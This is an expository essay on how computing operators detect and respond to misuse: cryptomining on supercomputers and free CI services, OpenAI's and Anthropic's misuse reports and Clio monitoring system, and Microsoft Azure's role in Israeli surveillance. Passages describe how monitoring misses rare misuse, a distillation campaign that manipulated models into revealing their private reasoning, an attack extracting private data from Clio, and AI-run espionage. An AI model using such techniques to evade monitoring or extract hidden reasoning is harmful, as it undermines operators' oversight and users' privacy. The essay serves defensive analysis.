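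Shutdowns also affect every honest user. ARCHER had 120,000 processor cores, so ten days offline would mean losing almost 29 million hours of single-core work. The operators of Isambard, another British supercomputer, took it offline too, although they found no evidence that the intruders had got in.

At Bath, Davenport required only the people who had used Balena while it was under attack to change their university passwords, not all of the university's about 25,000 users. Online exams were about to start for the first time, and a general reset might have locked students out. The risk was that intruders had used Balena to reach an account outside the group.

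Later that month, Britain's research software engineers discussed permanently requiring a second proof of identity at each login. Some thought this was excessive and might hamper research, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). Automated programs that move data or submit jobs need to reconnect without a person to approve it. Others replied that the second proof would keep an attacker from moving between systems, and that many American centres already required it. The engineers also listed several workarounds, such as running the automated programs inside the centre's own secure network.

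### Recognising a miner at work

Usage accounting is the simplest way to look for miners. Centres record each job against a project, so they can ask about a sudden rise in a project's hours. But the researcher in the NSF case was using time that belonged to approved projects, and an intruder with control of the whole machine can bypass the accounting.

Another way to detect mining is to look at how a program behaves. A miner keeps processors steadily busy for days, reads and writes little data on disk, and exchanges small messages with a "pool", a service that divides work and earnings among many miners. A climate model also keeps processors busy, but it writes large files and its processors constantly exchange data. Some legitimate programs, such as those that repeat a small calculation with millions of random inputs, look much more like mining.

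Rice's theorem means that no test of behaviour can identify every mining program. However, a miner has to send its answers somewhere to earn anything, and an operator can watch or block outgoing connections. An intruder may get around this with a proxy, a machine that passes messages on for others. SecurityWeek reported that some of the computers hijacked in 2020 served as proxies for Monero mining.

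False alarms are as much of a problem here as in a review of every research project, but a second test can remove most of them. Suppose a centre runs a million jobs a year, 20 of them mining, and its detector flags all 20 along with about 1,000 legitimate jobs. If only one in a hundred of those legitimate jobs also keeps a connection open to an unfamiliar address, staff who investigate only jobs with both signs would check about 10 legitimate jobs. They would miss any mining job that hid its connection.

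In a more recent case, attackers hid cryptocurrency mining at a site in the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which joins about 150 centres that process data from experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. An administrator noticed that a computer was under unusually heavy load, but the first checks found no direct sign of infection because the attackers had installed software that concealed their programs, according to CERN's *Incident Report* (2024). Six months earlier, people calling themselves security researchers had told the site about its weaknesses, and some of them had then started mining there. The site had tried to reinstall its machines, but the attackers kept their access.

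*The cost of compromise* (CERN Computer Security Office, 2025) estimates the losses in what appears to be the same case. The site had been offline since October 2024, and five administrators had spent four months on little else. CERN expected the total to reach 30 to 40 person-months of work and 10% of the site's investment in computing. The 10% seems slightly high, since even eight months offline would be only about 8% of the eight-year hardware lifespan that CERN assumed. The attackers may have made tens of thousands of dollars. The office's undated article *Allô? International response here* says that the luckiest attacker on the grid made $2,000 and went to jail.

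CERN argued that the same money would have bought good security beforehand, and that the site would have to buy it now anyway. This comparison is fair only for a site that will be attacked. If one of the 150 centres had such an incident each year, the average centre would lose 40/150 of a person-month, or less than six working days, plus a small fraction of its computing. That might pay for some monitoring but not for a security specialist. The argument is much stronger for this site, which had already received a detailed warning.

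The average centre could instead share the work with others. CERN usually coordinates the response to incidents across the grid, and it exchanges information with EGI and with a group that serves research networks in five English-speaking countries. This applies the computer emergency response team (CERT) model to research computing. Sharing information helped in the NSF case, where the second centre looked for mining only after the first had warned it.

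### The end of free minutes

Commercial companies had a different problem because they gave strangers free computing time. GitHub and GitLab host programmers' code and offer "continuous integration", which automatically runs tests whenever someone changes a program. Miners could open a free account and submit a mining program as if it were a test.

GitHub (2021) reported in April that abuse was slowing its service and shutting out open-source projects. According to TechBeacon, Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that every provider of free computing was under some level of mining attack, and that miners were "also stealing engineer time". Each time GitHub's engineers learned to detect one method, the miners found another.

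GitHub responded by requiring a project's maintainers to approve the first tests from any new contributor, which moved some of the screening from the company to volunteers. On a mailing list for the scientific software SciPy, one developer called these approvals tiring for large projects. Gommers (2021), in *GitHub actions restrictions*, replied that they were not too bad. Friedman had earlier defended running outsiders' tests without making maintainers judge each one.

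GitLab relied more on limits that work without recognising mining. GitLab (2021) announced that from May 2021 new free users would have to provide a payment card before they could run tests on the company's machines. GitLab checked the card with a one-dollar authorisation but did not charge it. The free allowance was 400 minutes a month. The allowance caps what a miner can earn from each account, and the card requirement makes it harder to open more accounts. Mining stops being profitable when another account costs more to set up than its 400 minutes would yield. GitLab expected the card check to make abuse more difficult and expensive, but not to end it.

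Public projects had been a large gap in these limits, because GitLab had given them a very high allowance to encourage open-source work. In July it introduced a monthly quota of 50,000 minutes for new public projects. A month has fewer than 45,000 minutes, so a single program could still have run continuously. In November GitLab announced quotas for older public projects too, except those in its open-source programme. It said the affected projects made up 5% of its usage.

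Other companies also cut back their free services. Chen, in *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, linked restrictions at GitLab, Travis CI and Shippable to the rising value of cryptocurrencies. The timing fits, but Chen was writing for a competitor, and the companies' explanations were vaguer. GitLab cited "usage" for its first cuts, in September 2020, and Travis CI cited "significant abuse". In 2022 Heroku, which runs web applications for its customers, announced the end of its free plans. Many students had used these plans to put their first program online. Heroku blamed the effort of managing "fraud and abuse" but didn't mention mining. Its cheapest plan for running an application then cost $7 a month.

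Some free computing has survived, including the 400 minutes a month that GitLab offers, according to its *Compute minutes*. Operators must still watch for miners, which may now include AI agents as well as people, but a small allowance limits how much computing each can take.

The card check was harder on people without cards. A student objected to it in *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, on GitLab's forum. Another user suggested giving everyone 60 minutes a month and raising the limit to 400 for those who verified a card. This small-scale form of tiered access would have let honest newcomers try the service, although a miner willing to open hundreds of accounts could have collected 60 minutes from each.

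## OpenAI's language model service: expected and actual misuse

GitLab could discourage mining by rationing minutes, because a miner needs a lot of computing to earn anything. Someone who misuses a language model may need only a few pages of text, so a company that hosts a model has to care about what its customers ask for as well as how much they use. Unlike a cloud company that cannot read its customers' data, it can usually check, because every request passes through the model on its own servers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a good test of foresight because it published a list of misuses it feared in 2019 and later reported what people had done with its service.

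### Four fears and a staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence in a similar style for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four malicious uses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. It also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate".

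OpenAI held back the full model because of these fears. It released a version 8% of the size, according to MIT Technology Review. In May it adopted a plan called staged release, under which it would publish larger versions one at a time and look for misuse after each. It released a version about a quarter of the full size that month and one about half the full size in August. OpenAI said then that malicious use of the half-size version, or a discovery by one of its research partners, might still change its plan to release the full model.

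OpenAI's partners found ways to misuse GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version. OpenAI considered this difference small, which made it more willing to release the full model, as it did in November. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

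That absence of evidence proves little. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI could learn of misuse only if someone talked about it or recognised the output. OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. A trial of a small model may also miss uses that need a more fluent one.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that a staged release may not reveal every use, and suggests letting a neutral third party choose the early users so that they try a wider range of uses. Partners who depend on the company for access may also hesitate to publish unflattering results.

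### Approving applications for GPT-3

OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers. From June 2020 developers could connect their software to it through an application programming interface (API), which passed text to the model and returned its continuation. OpenAI could see the requests, limit their number and close accounts, as a supercomputing centre can. It had given up this control over GPT-2 when it published that model for anyone to download.

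OpenAI first offered access to GPT-3 as a private trial with a waiting list. It held the model back from developers until it had written content guidelines, according to a news digest from the First Amendment Coalition, and it prohibited projects that let people knowingly generate political, sexually explicit, violent or hateful material. Before offering an application to the public, a developer had to describe it to OpenAI, whose staff reviewed the intended use. Quotas limited how much text each customer could process. When OpenAI was unsure about a type of use, such as writing long documents, it tested that use with a few customers first.

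Reviewing applications takes far less work than reviewing users, since one application may serve thousands of people. But the review covers what the developer plans to build, and people may use the product in ways the developer didn't intend.

OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. In March 2023, when it opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers, it also stopped reviewing applications before launch, citing better automated monitoring. In under three years, it had replaced most of its screening with responding to misuse after it happened. It also had a commercial reason, because developers waiting for approval are not yet paying customers. The retrospective does not report how many applications reviewers refused or how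 many of those would have done harm, so outsiders cannot tell what the company lost by dropping the review.

### AI Dungeon

One early GPT-3 customer was Latitude, a small company in Utah that made a text adventure game called AI Dungeon. Players could type any action they liked, and the model wrote what happened next, whereas the designers of an ordinary adventure game write every scene beforehand.

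In May 2021 Tom Simonite reported in *Wired* that a new monitoring system at OpenAI had found some players using the game to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act at once. In late April Latitude introduced an automatic filter and said its staff would review flagged stories. Players complained that the filter flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and that employees would read private fiction that broke no rule. Latitude later stopped having staff read unpublished stories.

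Anyone reviewing the application could have seen that a game in which players may type anything will produce some sexual content. There is no record of whether OpenAI's reviewers considered this particular kind. The game had been running on GPT-3 for most of a year before the monitoring system revealed the problem, so approval had given OpenAI little protection against it. OpenAI's response was also indirect, because its customer was Latitude, not the players. It could have cut off the whole game, including players who had done nothing wrong, but instead it pressed Latitude to write and enforce a narrower rule. The hurried filter that followed still affected many innocent players.

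### The misuse OpenAI found by 2022

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. It had designed its guidelines and monitoring mainly around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software. It had paid particular attention to influence operations, campaigns that try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Yet the OpenAI retrospective reports that people misused the service for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

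OpenAI had foreseen spam, which was on the 2019 list, but misjudged how common it would be. The role-playing is closer to an unforeseen use. The abusive text on the 2019 list was meant for social media, where it could hurt someone, whereas a person can act out a fantasy with a model in private. OpenAI says it did not anticipate some kinds of misuse and underestimated how common others would be. It gives no numbers for either, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it foresaw.

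OpenAI also identified a danger correctly but chose the wrong safeguard. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of the text GPT-3 could produce. When it let a few customers generate longer text, it found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think short posts that spread misleading content or make it look popular might be the greater risk. OpenAI corrected its mistake through a small, reversible trial, much as Collingridge recommended.

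The retrospective may understate influence operations, since professional propagandists probably hide better than people selling fake medicine. But OpenAI had been looking hardest for political content and still found so much other misuse, which makes the retrospective's main conclusion more convincing.

OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to act on misuse when it had no clear policy against it. The NSF supercomputing centres had less trouble dealing with a cryptocurrency miner, because mining plainly broke their rule against private gain. A broad rule against "harmful" text is harder to apply because people can disagree about what counts as harmful.

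### Finding uses that nobody has named

A filter looks for kinds of misuse that someone has already described. To find other kinds, an operator has to look at what people are doing, but a popular service handles millions of conversations a day, many of them private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built for this purpose.

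Clio starts by having a model summarise each conversation, leaving out private details. Other software turns each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard method called *k*-means then sorts the conversations into groups. It assigns each conversation to the nearest of *k* central points, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats. This reduces the total

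‖*x*₁ − *c*₁‖² + ‖*x*₂ − *c*₂‖² + … + ‖*x*ₙ − *c*ₙ‖²

where *x* is the embedding of a conversation and *c* is the centre of its group. Nobody has to tell the software what the groups are about.

A model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and description for the group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, since a description of a small group might identify someone. A model also removes any description that still contains private information. Finally, Clio arranges the remaining groups from general to specific so that analysts can browse them. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

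To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, the groups it produced contained no private data. The accuracy test shows that Clio can recover ordinary topics, but it is much weaker evidence that Clio can find misuse, which is rarer and which people try to disguise.

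The misuse Anthropic caught is better evidence. Using Clio, Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that judged them one at a time would not have flagged them. Staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned it. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude.

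Comparison with Clio's groups showed that the existing filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The filters also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. Tamkin and colleagues used another model's ratings to decide which conversations were worrying, so some of these apparent errors may instead be errors in the ratings.

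All the banned accounts had broken existing rules. Clio found patterns that nobody had described, but it did not uncover a new category of harm. After Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected dangers. The published report describes how staff improved safeguards and took action against accounts, but it doesn't mention any new kind of harm. People must also still make the hardest judgement, which is recognising that a group called something like "formulaic content generation" deserves a closer look.

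Clio is likely to miss rare misuse. Ten strange conversations among a million add so little to the total above that *k*-means will usually attach them to a larger group, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Clio also hides small groups to protect privacy, though in safety investigations Anthropic turns this rule off and lets a few authorised employees trace results to accounts. Some business customers have agreements that keep their data out of the analysis.

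Anthropic has since used Clio to study how people use Claude at work, in a series of reports called the Economic Index. Other researchers have developed *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an attack that extracts private information from the descriptions Clio produces. If such attacks work in practice, an operator will have to publish less detail or hide larger groups, which would leave outsiders who might report misuse with less to examine.

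### Influence operations arrive

OpenAI began publishing regular reports on misuse in 2024, and Anthropic followed in 2025. Influence operations, which OpenAI feared in 2019, are the most common type of case in its recent reports.

Most of these influence operations reached few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably came from China, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Most of their posts received little or no response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers an elaborate fake research institute that also seems to have had a small audience. But in October OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America five on a six-step scale of how far such campaigns spread. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level, according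 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An Iranian operation in the same report had placed almost 100 articles under invented names.

OpenAI's original fear therefore looks premature in hindsight, but not mistaken. How well a prediction matches events depends on when they are compared, and March 2022 was too early to judge this one.

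The threat profile was still wrong about how people would use the model. In the Russian case, OpenAI mostly saw the operators use ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and seldom to write propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later returned to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI learned about the wider operation only because the user asked for these edits. In NIST's terms, the model would have added little marginal risk, because the organisation had hundreds of staff and other AI models to use.

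### Old crimes done faster

How much of the reported misuse is new depends on the definition of "new in kind". Under a strict definition, which includes only harms that could not have existed before AI models, very little of it is new.

Five reports that OpenAI published between February and October 2026 describe 13 cases. Nine are influence operations, two are scams, and one is a set of deceptive emails and requests for information about Americans. These kinds of activity all existed before language models. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes the remaining case, in which people manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing the private reasoning the models produce before answering. Another developer could use that reasoning to train a rival model, a practice called distillation.

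Like cryptocurrency mining, distillation became worthwhile only when a new technology made the computer's output valuable. OpenAI's fears in 2019 did not include it, although Florian Tramèr and colleagues had shown in 2016 how to copy simpler hosted models by sending them queries. By this count, one case in 13, or about 8%, is new in kind. None is new if distillation is classed more broadly as copying a competitor's product, which companies have long tried to do.

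Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern, sorting cases from December 2025 to August 2026 into cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Of these, only distillation would be impossible without an AI model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the report names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories accused of copying Anthropic's models.

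*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a larger count, for computer crime alone. Guru and colleagues compared the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year with ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. All 13,873 actions fitted an existing entry, so by this measure none of the misuse was new. However, they had chosen accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, and the catalogue has no entry for an AI system that runs an attack by itself. One group had used Claude to carry out most stages of an espionage campaign. Its list of techniques looked much like that of dozens of less dangerous users, because the novelty lay in how the AI linked the techniques.

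So AI has mostly changed how fast the work is done and who can do it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found criminals adding AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". A scam network in Cambodia, for example, used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Anthropic's 2026 cases go further. A Russian espionage group had AI agents rewrite its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. Other criminals took about three hours to get from one stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems.

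An existing response to a crime can fail when the crime gets faster. If an investigation takes a day and the theft takes three hours, banning the account protects only future victims. Anthropic has therefore added automatic checks to its most capable models that block some requests as they arrive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also lists blocking safeguards alongside monitoring. The operators had foreseen these crimes, but the attacks are now so fast that operators must put part of the response in place beforehand.

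### What companies leave out

Neither company publishes a random sample of misuse. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. If so, the cases should overstate how much misuse is new, yet most of them involve familiar crimes. The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned for computer crime that year. Without a count of all the cases, readers can't tell how common each kind of misuse is.

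A company can also report only the misuse it learns about. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as its sources. A skilled user who avoids all of these will not appear in any report. Guru and colleagues found that the share of users they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, but acknowledged that better detection may explain some of the rise.

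The companies' interests may influence what they publish. OpenAI's June report was about foreign criticism of American data centres and of OpenAI itself. A company that builds data centres has a reason to publicise hostile propaganda about them, even when hardly anyone saw it, though the campaigns may well have been as described. The scam figures come from the criminals' own messages, and OpenAI could not confirm them. An outside body with access to a random sample of banned accounts could check how typical the published cases are.

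### Fuller access for vetted users

Blocking requests creates a problem for people who defend computers, because they often need the same help as attackers. Both may want to find a flaw in a program or test whether someone could exploit it, so inspecting a request does not always reveal whether a defender or an attacker sent it.

Anthropic responds by vetting users. Guru and colleagues report that its most capable models block clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, for everyone. Defenders can continue using the models for riskier tasks with legitimate uses through a Cyber Verification Program. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies what its most capable model can do in an attack before offering it to the wider public. OpenAI has also started a programme for defenders, which it announced in its *Security* news in September 2026 under the title "Daybreak for Frontline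 Defenders".

These schemes bring back a narrower form of the advance screening that OpenAI dropped in 2023. In 2020 every developer had to wait for approval, including those who only wanted to summarise documents. Now most people can start immediately, and the companies examine only those who ask for help with sensitive work. Tiering access by type of task suits language models better than the GovAI proposal to review large requests, because a harmful request can be short.

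Anthropic's September report provides some evidence that its safeguards work. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved the company's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. However, those models were newer than the others, so criminals had less time to misuse them, and the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

Vetting customers also doesn't stop criminals from stealing their accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals took a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A vetted defender's key would be more useful to them, so the provider still has to monitor the people it trusts most. An applicant may also have both a respectable record and a criminal one. Another attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two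 of the companies they had broken into and extorted. A reviewer checking that person's experience might have counted the rewards in their favour.

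## Microsoft's cloud and Israeli military surveillance

According to a press investigation, an Israeli intelligence unit stored intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud. Vetting can fail because an applicant hides a criminal record or a thief steals an approved account, but Microsoft knew who this customer was. It also says its terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Yet Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it had found no misuse, and it cut off part of the service only after journalists had described the system in detail.

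### A first review that found nothing

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that Israel's military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance. Internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions (customer accounts for buying services) to Unit 8200, which intercepts communications much like the US National Security Agency. *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, a later AP story carried by SecurityWeek, recounts these findings.

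Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help establish the facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the company's terms. It described the ministry as a standard commercial customer that bought software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. Microsoft had also given Israel limited emergency help to rescue hostages after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others.

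Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what happens in Israel's government cloud, which other companies supply. But neither limit explains why the review missed the phone calls, because journalists later traced them to Azure, in Microsoft's own data centres.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, offers a different explanation, that staff in Israel who understood the project may have concealed it from the reviewers. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports a similar allegation against the company's local managers. Microsoft declined to respond to Globes. If the allegation is true, interviewing more people in the same office might not have helped.

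### The report of 6 August

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published their joint investigation on 6 August 2025, based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a separate, customised area of Azure.

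Until then the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it had classed as suspects. On Azure it began to store the calls of millions, aiming for "a million calls an hour". Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the collection to plan airstrikes in Gaza. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the stored calls for an excuse. Several sources defended the project, saying it had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

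The leaked documents suggested that Israel's military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 Magazine cautioned that it was unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. CTech's *Microsoft cuts off Israel’s Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* puts the intercepted calls at 8,000 terabytes.

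The reporters equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio, which implies 128 kilobits per second, a common rate for music files. Telephone networks usually use 64 kilobits per second or less, so the same space could hold at least twice as many hours of calls. It could also hold far fewer if images or backups took up much of the space.

Microsoft disputed the account of its leaders' role. A spokesperson said Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that the company's work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that Microsoft had never been aware of the surveillance. The Israeli military said it worked with companies under legally supervised agreements and in accordance with international law. After publication, the military added that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and had not done so before. Microsoft's own findings seven weeks later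 are hard to reconcile with that denial.

### Reaching a finding without reading the data

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, calling the new allegations "additional and precise". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct the review, with technical help from a consulting firm. The first review had also used an outside firm, so outside help alone does not explain the different result. The August report gave investigators a particular unit, a type of data and a country in which to look for it.

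On 25 September the company's president told staff that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The investigators reviewed Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the customer's files.

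A cloud provider collects many such records simply to run its data centres and send out bills:

| Record | What the provider can learn | What it cannot learn from this record |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and account details | Which organisation is the customer and who pays | What each of the customer's units is doing |
| Storage and traffic meters | How much data the customer keeps or moves, and when | Whether the data are phone calls, images or backups |
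| Data centre location | Which country holds the data | Where the customer obtained the data |
| Type of service | Whether the customer uses storage, translation or speech recognition | Whose words the customer is translating |
| Staff messages and support work | What the customer asked engineers to build | What the customer kept from them |

Confidentiality hides the contents of customers' files, and usually their purpose, from the cloud provider. Part of the barrier is technical, because customers can encrypt data with keys the provider does not hold, and some processors keep data encrypted in memory while a program is using it. The rest is policy, and Microsoft says it does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons", according to Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. A company that hosts an AI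 model can analyse the requests its users send, as Anthropic does with Clio, but a hospital or newspaper would have good reason to avoid a cloud company that looked through its files.

An invented example shows how billing records and a press report can support each other. Suppose that 5 of a provider's 1,000 large government customers use it for mass surveillance. For any one customer, the odds are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. Heavy storage combined with heavy translation is 16 times as common among those 5 customers as among the rest, and a detailed press report about a customer is 50 times as likely if the allegation is true. The new odds are

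(1 / 199) × 16 × 50 ≈ 4

or about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The billing pattern alone would raise the probability from 0.5% to only about 7%, and the press report alone to 20%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. In the Azure case they overlapped, since the reporters had obtained Microsoft documents, so the combination was worth less than this calculation implies. Smith nevertheless acknowledged that the Guardian's outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments.

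Microsoft says in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it also let ministry representatives provide information showing that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms. A provider can ask for such information without reading any files, and a customer with an innocent explanation has a strong reason to give it. Microsoft has not disclosed what the representatives said.

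Microsoft's published finding is narrower than some accounts of it, such as the AP's report that the review had uncovered evidence of a breach of Microsoft's terms. Smith did not say outright that the ministry had broken the terms, or specify which parts of the Guardian's reporting the evidence supported. A company can stop selling a service on weaker evidence than a court would need to convict, but Palestinians cannot learn from Microsoft's finding whether their calls were in the collection.

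### A cutoff after the data had moved

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions and services on 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's report, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It did not name the unit affected, and it declined to tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military held.

The cutoff may have done little to disrupt the surveillance. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites a Guardian report that Unit 8200 had quickly moved its data out of the Netherlands, reportedly to Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that Israeli officials said the unit had backed up its data before losing access and that the military's capabilities had suffered no damage. The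 officials had an interest in playing down the loss, but moving the data was certainly feasible. Transferring 8,000 terabytes in 50 days would have required an average of about 15 gigabits per second, well within the capacity of a large data centre. The transfer would also have been conspicuous on Microsoft's traffic meters.

Microsoft could have frozen the account on 6 August, but it would have been acting on a newspaper report it had not yet checked. It might also have locked a military out of data it needed for lawful purposes during a war. Berger warns that if companies often cut off security agencies that store data with them, the agencies may stop relying on private providers. A freeze that blocked deletion and export but allowed access might have preserved the evidence, but it would have let the surveillance continue while lawyers investigated.

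In December 2025 the campaign group Eko asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission to investigate Microsoft over the transfer, citing employees' allegations that the company had helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). The complaint alleges that the transfer began the day after the Guardian's report and offers the regulator access to whistleblowers, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025). The commission said it was assessing the complaint, Al-Monitor (2025) reported. European data protection authorities can demand documents and access to personal data, so they could establish facts that journalists and Microsoft's lawyers were unable to check.

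Whistleblowers' records led to another complaint in December 2026, when Eko and a Dutch group, The Rights Forum, asked the Dutch regulator to investigate Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or travel. According to Anadolu Agency, the groups say Microsoft's Dutch servers handle some of the app's security and login functions. The Israeli unit that operates the app says it complies with national privacy rules. Microsoft has promised to answer regulators' questions.

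Globes reported in May 2026 that, by some estimates, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their computing to Amazon and Google. Those companies have reportedly signed agreements that make it harder for them to withdraw service from the Israeli government. So when one provider enforces its rules, the customer may move to another that is less able to cut off service.

### Critics and the reforms of June 2026

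Critics inside and outside Microsoft welcomed the cutoff but considered it too narrow. Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after protests, is an organiser of No Azure for Apartheid, a group that Microsoft employees founded in 2024. He called the cutoff a "significant and unprecedented win" but said it left most of the military's contract intact. Amnesty International wanted Microsoft to examine all its sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) publicised a similar request from six rights organisations and argued that years of reporting on the occupation had given the company ample reason to check more closely.

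In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, was stepping down. Globes linked his departure to an investigation of the subsidiary's work with the ministry, and reported that several governance managers had also left and that Microsoft France had taken over the subsidiary. The National (2026) reported that Microsoft's announcement praised Haimovich's record and that No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to cover up its actions.

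On 4 June 2026 Microsoft announced that the inquiry was complete (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Its summary reports no change in Covington's factual findings since September and lists five areas of reform. Microsoft is strengthening its checks before signing national security contracts, and it will periodically review its policies as a project or political situation changes. It is giving employees more guidance on acceptable use and on when to escalate a question, and is reconsidering how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.

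The last reform is Trusted Technology Review, a channel Microsoft introduced in late 2025. Employees can use it to report concerns anonymously about how the company develops or deploys technology. Microsoft says its usual rules against retaliation apply. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) also describes these measures.

The reforms address plausible causes of the failure. Periodic reviews matter because a contract signed for ordinary storage can later come to cover other uses. The work on clearances may matter even more, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may have a legal duty to keep secrets from colleagues at headquarters. An anonymous channel protects that employee from a manager but does not remove the legal duty. Microsoft promises clearer guidance but does not say how an employee should resolve a conflict between secrecy law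 and company policy.

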